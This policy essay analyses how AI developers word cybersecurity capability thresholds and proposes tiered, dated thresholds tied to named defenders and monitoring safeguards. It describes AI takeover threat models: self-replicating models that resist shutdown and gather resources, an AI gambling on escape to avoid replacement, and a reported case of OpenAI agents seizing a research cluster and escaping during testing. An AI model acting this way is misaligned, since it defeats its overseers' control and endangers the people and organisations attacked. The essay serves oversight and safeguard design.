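The wording of a capability threshold affects which safeguards a model needs. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the capability levels counts as safe enough to develop further and release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. Cybersecurity is the only area where OpenAI's High level also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, and then only for large-scale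 use inside the company. The wording of its cybersecurity threshold therefore matters more for takeover than the rest of the framework.

### The wording in force

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". "Reasonably hardened" suggests an ordinary, competently run organisation. The second condition doesn't specify a defender, and a flaw in a forgotten server is relevant to anyone who wants a foothold there. Since either condition is enough, a model reaches the level by meeting the easier one. In a post on strengthening cyber resilience, OpenAI described the same level as covering attacks on "well-defended systems", which sounds like a stronger defender than "reasonably hardened targets".

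The Critical level also has two conditions. One is that a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The other is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" given only a general goal. Neither condition specifies whether anyone is watching the system.

| Level | What a model must be able to do | Whose defences the wording implies | Kind of step it resembles |
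|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Ordinary, competent organisations | Quantity |
| OpenAI High (alternative condition) | Automate the use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Anyone running the flawed software | Weakest-link |
| OpenAI Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems | Makers of important software, and its most careful users | Strongest-defender |
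| OpenAI Critical (alternative condition) | Carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" | Strong organisations, watched or not | Strongest-defender |
| Google's cyber level | Add enough expected harm | Everybody together | Quantity |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | Nobody in particular | – |
| OpenAI's replication category | Survive, copy itself and acquire resources | Whoever is easiest to hide from or rent from | Weakest-link |

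Google's September 2025 cyber threshold, as reproduced by Anterola and colleagues, covers models that help with major cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm adds up losses across all victims, so it depends on how many of them are weak. Suppose a model would let criminals breach 10,000 firms, costing each firm $50,000, or $500 million in all. If half the firms repaired the relevant flaws, the model would add only $250 million in losses. The same model could therefore cross the threshold or fall below it, depending on how well firms defend themselves. In April 2026 Google added "tracked" levels, which catch significant risks below its critical levels, for several kinds of risk but not for cyber.

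Anthropic's policy once had a placeholder category for cyber, which described sophisticated, destructive attacks but left the threshold and safeguards undecided. Anterola and colleagues found that the February 2026 rewrite dropped this category. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking skills, but it has not committed to act on any result. It therefore does not choose in advance which defender to measure models against, and leaves that choice to whoever judges each model.

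OpenAI's replication category describes a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gain the resources to keep growing. The definition specifies no target, but finding one careless seller of computing power is not enough to qualify, because the model must also commit crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The model must do this without using abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere, such as hacking. The definition therefore combines one of the easiest steps in a takeover with a requirement for enormous harm, and it excludes an AI that breaks into a neglected network and quietly stays there. OpenAI studies replication as a research category and does not yet treat it as a threshold.

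*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scored twelve developers' policies against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The word "hardened" is similarly vague without one. Stelling and colleagues also found that measures against loss of control were vastly underdeveloped, and that most developers described open research directions instead of safeguards.

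The Loss of Control Playbook by Stix and colleagues leaves capability thresholds out of its scope. It argues that nobody understands well enough how a model's abilities and inclinations contribute to loss of control, so policymakers should concentrate on things they can already manage, namely where people deploy an AI system, what it can act on, and what they allow it to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, does have tiers for loss of control. Its top tier includes the example of a model that might gain resources and expand "against active countermeasures", which is the clearest reference to active defenders in any of these documents. But it is only an example, and OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

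### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached its Critical threshold. It had rated its earlier models High. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model.

OpenAI based this on benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen that benchmark in training, OpenAI made a new one from 20 serious flaws published more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

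This evidence fits the condition about critical systems better than the one about attacking hardened targets from start to finish. The companies that maintain browsers and operating systems are strong defenders, but the organisations that use these products may have other defences that an attacker would also have to beat. Many organisations use the same few products, however, so a flaw in one can expose strong and weak targets alike until they install the fix. The published examples involved two products, while OpenAI's wording refers to "many" systems.

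Later results partly support the designation. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November a more specialised model helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on Zero Energy, where nobody was defending the network, but it failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. Critical therefore looks like a reasonable label for what Astra can do to strong software and unwatched networks. It is much less clear that Astra can beat an organisation whose staff respond during the attack.

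OpenAI's post on Astra says the safeguards must cover both malicious users and the model acting without authorisation. For a misaligned model that hasn't escaped, the first strong defender is OpenAI itself, and OpenAI's own agents had already gained full control of one of its research clusters that summer. OpenAI had rated no model above High at the time, but starting inside the company made up for a good deal of missing ability.

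The rating also came before OpenAI had finished rewriting its rules. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest run until 28 August, and then concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. When a company commits to specifying safeguards later, outsiders have little to check such a conclusion against.

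### A common floor

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard that outsiders could check. A model would need extra safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, AISI's undefended company network, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and fixed supporting software. Higher levels would cover finding flaws without human help and then breaking into hardened targets from start to finish. They note that AI systems have already found many real flaws in open-source software, where one project reported 203 confirmed cases, so AI may already have passed the level for finding flaws in that kind of software.

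Anterola and colleagues' rule for the lowest level requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. One success in any number of attempts satisfies this. After one success in ten, for instance, the lower end of a 95% interval is about 0.25%. The result therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the testers make. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of crossing the level in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. The number of attempts is effectively part of the threshold, so Anterola and colleagues want it fixed in advance.

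The case for a common floor is strong. In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and introduced new safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones but triggered no rule in Anthropic's policy, which had none for cyber. A common floor would have required both companies to act.

A fixed test sets an absolute requirement, though, so its result stays the same however much real defences improve or decay. The levels also don't include active defenders.

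### Naming the target, the step and the date

A threshold could name the class of target, such as a small firm with no security staff or a company with a security team on duty all night. It should also state what access the model starts with. Stix and colleagues rightly emphasise permissions, because an agent with administrator rights needs no hacking skill to reach whatever those rights cover. To meet the threshold "can take control of a leading laboratory's research systems", a model might need extraordinary ability if it starts outside the laboratory but only fairly ordinary ability if it starts inside.

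The required odds matter as much as the target. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that its sections on safeguards don't specify any level of assurance, and its author is moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber. Thresholds need stated odds too. Poor odds are enough for a foothold but not for an attack on a major state, so the tests need different sizes:

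| Success rate the test should rule out | Failures in a row needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 50% | 5 |

In the ten attempts typical of AISI's published results, a model with a 2% success rate would usually fail every time, so ten failures are poor evidence that a model can't get a foothold. Running 149 attempts on a simple network would be affordable. It would cost about $12,700 if each attempt cost $85, as a full-length run of Claude Opus did on The Last Ones. Tests against strong defenders need fewer attempts, but each one takes a lot of a security team's time. Defending a network through 29 attempts of 15.4 hours each, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, would take almost 19 days around the clock.

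Setting a separate threshold for each of the three kinds of step would stop the easiest condition from determining the threshold for all of them. It would also allow different safeguards. Keeping the model isolated and monitored at all times is a safeguard against footholds, but a model that could beat the strongest defenders may be too dangerous to develop further.

Some of OpenAI's capability thresholds already include dates. They measure help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and the speed of AI research against its speed in 2024. The cyber threshold has no date, so a "reasonably hardened" target might be harder to breach in 2026 than in 2025, or easier if its owner hasn't updated it. If the threshold specified the date and the state of defence, evaluators could tell whether a model had improved or its targets had got weaker.

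Developers would then need to retest when either side changed. Both OpenAI and Google already reassess models after substantial improvements, and OpenAI also does so when it changes how people can use a model. Neither lists a change in the world's defences as a trigger. For example, someone could discover a flaw in a security product that thousands of firms use, or many defenders could switch to the same AI system. The passage of time is also reason enough to retest. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold between annual tests and by a little over half between quarterly tests.

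### A rewritten threshold

OpenAI could split its High level into three, each with its own safeguards. The figures in the example below are illustrative. At every level, the model has no human help, starts outside the target's systems with ordinary internet access, and faces targets defended as they were in September 2026.

| Level | The model can… | What OpenAI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | Get lasting access to the networks of small firms with no security staff in at least 2% of attempts | Isolate the model and monitor it live in every training run, test and deployment |
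| Resources | Take $200 million in a year from organisations with ordinary commercial security | Verify powerful users, limit large groups of agents, and warn banks and cloud companies |
| Strong defender | Reach the most protected part of a fully updated network, against a security team working around the clock with the best AI available, in at least 10% of first attempts | Stop development until outside evaluators accept the safeguards |

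OpenAI would repeat the tests every three months, after any substantial change to the model, and after any event that weakened a large class of targets. A fourth level would use the same wording as the third but start the model inside OpenAI's own network, to cover the first defender a misaligned model would face.

The 10% figure is well below 50% because an AI that expected its developer to replace it might gamble on a small chance of success. The strong-defender level also has to allow for what the AI could gain along the way. In the earlier worked example, an AI that started at 7 could beat a state at 10 by collecting computing power first, yet it would have fallen below a threshold of 10. Testers can either give the model the extra computing power it could plausibly obtain or set the level lower.

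The resources level is the hardest to test because evaluators can't let a model steal $200 million. They would have to combine the model's success rate on ordinary company networks with breach records and estimates of how much stolen money a thief can spend. The result would be rough, but the existing High level, which is mainly about the scale of attacks, contains no figure at all.

### How the models of 2026 would have fared

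The next table applies several possible targets to models that researchers tested in 2026. Where no test exists, the entry is a judgement based on how related models performed.

| Model | Developer's own rating | Undefended company network (the common floor) | Hardened network, nobody watching | Hardened network, active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | Not crossed: 0 of 10 | Probably not crossed | Probably not crossed |
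| GPT-5.5 | High | Crossed: 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the source | Probably not crossed | Probably not crossed |
| Mythos Preview | None | Crossed: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version | Not known | Not known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Presumably crossed | Not crossed: no successes | Probably not crossed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Presumably crossed | Crossed: 11 of 11 | Not known: 52% on evading detection |

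All five models would probably have crossed a foothold level, because small, neglected networks are easier to attack than The Last Ones, and even Opus 4.6 completed half of its steps on average. None of the five has a published result for the resources level.

A threshold's wording affects how we judge developers' decisions as well as how we rank models. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as High, which seems right on these results, since both could attack an undefended company network and Sol couldn't beat a hardened one. OpenAI then gave a higher rating to GPT-6 Astra, the first of these models known to beat the hardened network. A threshold that named the target would have clearly separated Astra from Sol, and would also have shown that nobody had published a test of Astra against the defenders who matter most for takeover.

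Dating and retesting would have affected Mythos Preview most. Within about a month, its April version and the newer one would have fallen on opposite sides of a threshold based on Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. We would still not know whether Astra meets a threshold that requires a fully updated network.

### Objections

If nearly every capable model can already get a foothold somewhere, a foothold threshold may seem pointless, and people can come to ignore it. Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, it acknowledged that on a literal reading many models already give "significant help" to people making such weapons, so it judged its models by the risk it had meant to describe and planned to revise the text.

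The foothold level is useful mainly because it makes safeguards permanent, and less so as a warning. The Hugging Face attack began in a test with reduced safeguards. Based on tests it ran later, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the attack. If a foothold level had required live monitoring during tests, the agents might well not have escaped. In August, OpenAI extended monitoring to all agentic uses of Astra, including training and evaluation. The level does little for models whose weights are already public, because no developer can monitor every copy.

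A capability threshold that triggers only when an AI can beat the strongest defender could trigger too late. AISI misjudged how long Zero Energy would hold, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there gave no warning. OpenAI deployed its first High-rated model in February and designated Astra Critical in September, so a developer may have only months between the two levels.

Developers can reduce this danger by acting before they are sure. OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August, 25 days before it designated Astra Critical, because it couldn't rule that level out. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels for the same purpose. But a developer that can't rule anything out has learned little. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that Google couldn't rule out various thresholds when it assessed the safety of its newest model. Partial results, such as how many steps a model completes before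 somebody stops it, would be more informative. The strong-defender level should therefore have a lower alert level, and a model that reached the alert level would need to be treated as having reached the higher one until testing cleared it.

No developer can measure the world's defences, and the strongest defenders have good reasons to keep theirs secret. Existing thresholds avoid this problem only by being vague. Even "reasonably hardened" is a claim about how well real organisations defend themselves. Estimating expected harm, as Google's threshold requires, takes far more information, including how many attacks would happen, how often they would succeed and what each would cost. Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate these figures but had to choose most of them themselves, and the estimate of total cybercrime they started from has a tenfold uncertainty range.

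A reference network is easier. AISI and its partners built Zero Energy in five months. A government could maintain a few such networks, each modelled on a class of organisation, and rebuild them every year. States that wouldn't publish their defences could test a model themselves and tell the developer only whether it had passed. The networks would be imperfect copies, as the faulty router in Zero Energy showed, but everyone could see what they contained and argue about it.

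A threshold that mentions defence could also help developers excuse greater capability, since any of them could claim the world was now better protected. Developers already make related allowances. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Google counts it in a model's favour if similar models are already public with few safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards everywhere. If three companies release models that criminals can use interchangeably, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would change very little, even though the three together cause all the harm.

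Better defence sometimes makes a given model less dangerous, so rules should sometimes allow for it, though perhaps by less than developers would like. Anterola and colleagues make a rough estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm, 73% of it from mass-market crime such as phishing. They assumed that AI gives defenders no help. If it instead prevented three quarters of the mass-market harm, about $31 billion a year would remain, still far above their $1 billion benchmark.

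The rules for changing a threshold can also favour caution. Evidence of weaker defences could tighten a level at once, while evidence of stronger ones would loosen it only after outside evaluators had retested the model on a rebuilt reference network. Better defences at large banks wouldn't change the foothold level, because they don't protect a neglected server. Defence by the developer's own models shouldn't count towards loosening the strong-defender level, since those models might share the flaw that the safeguards are meant to contain.
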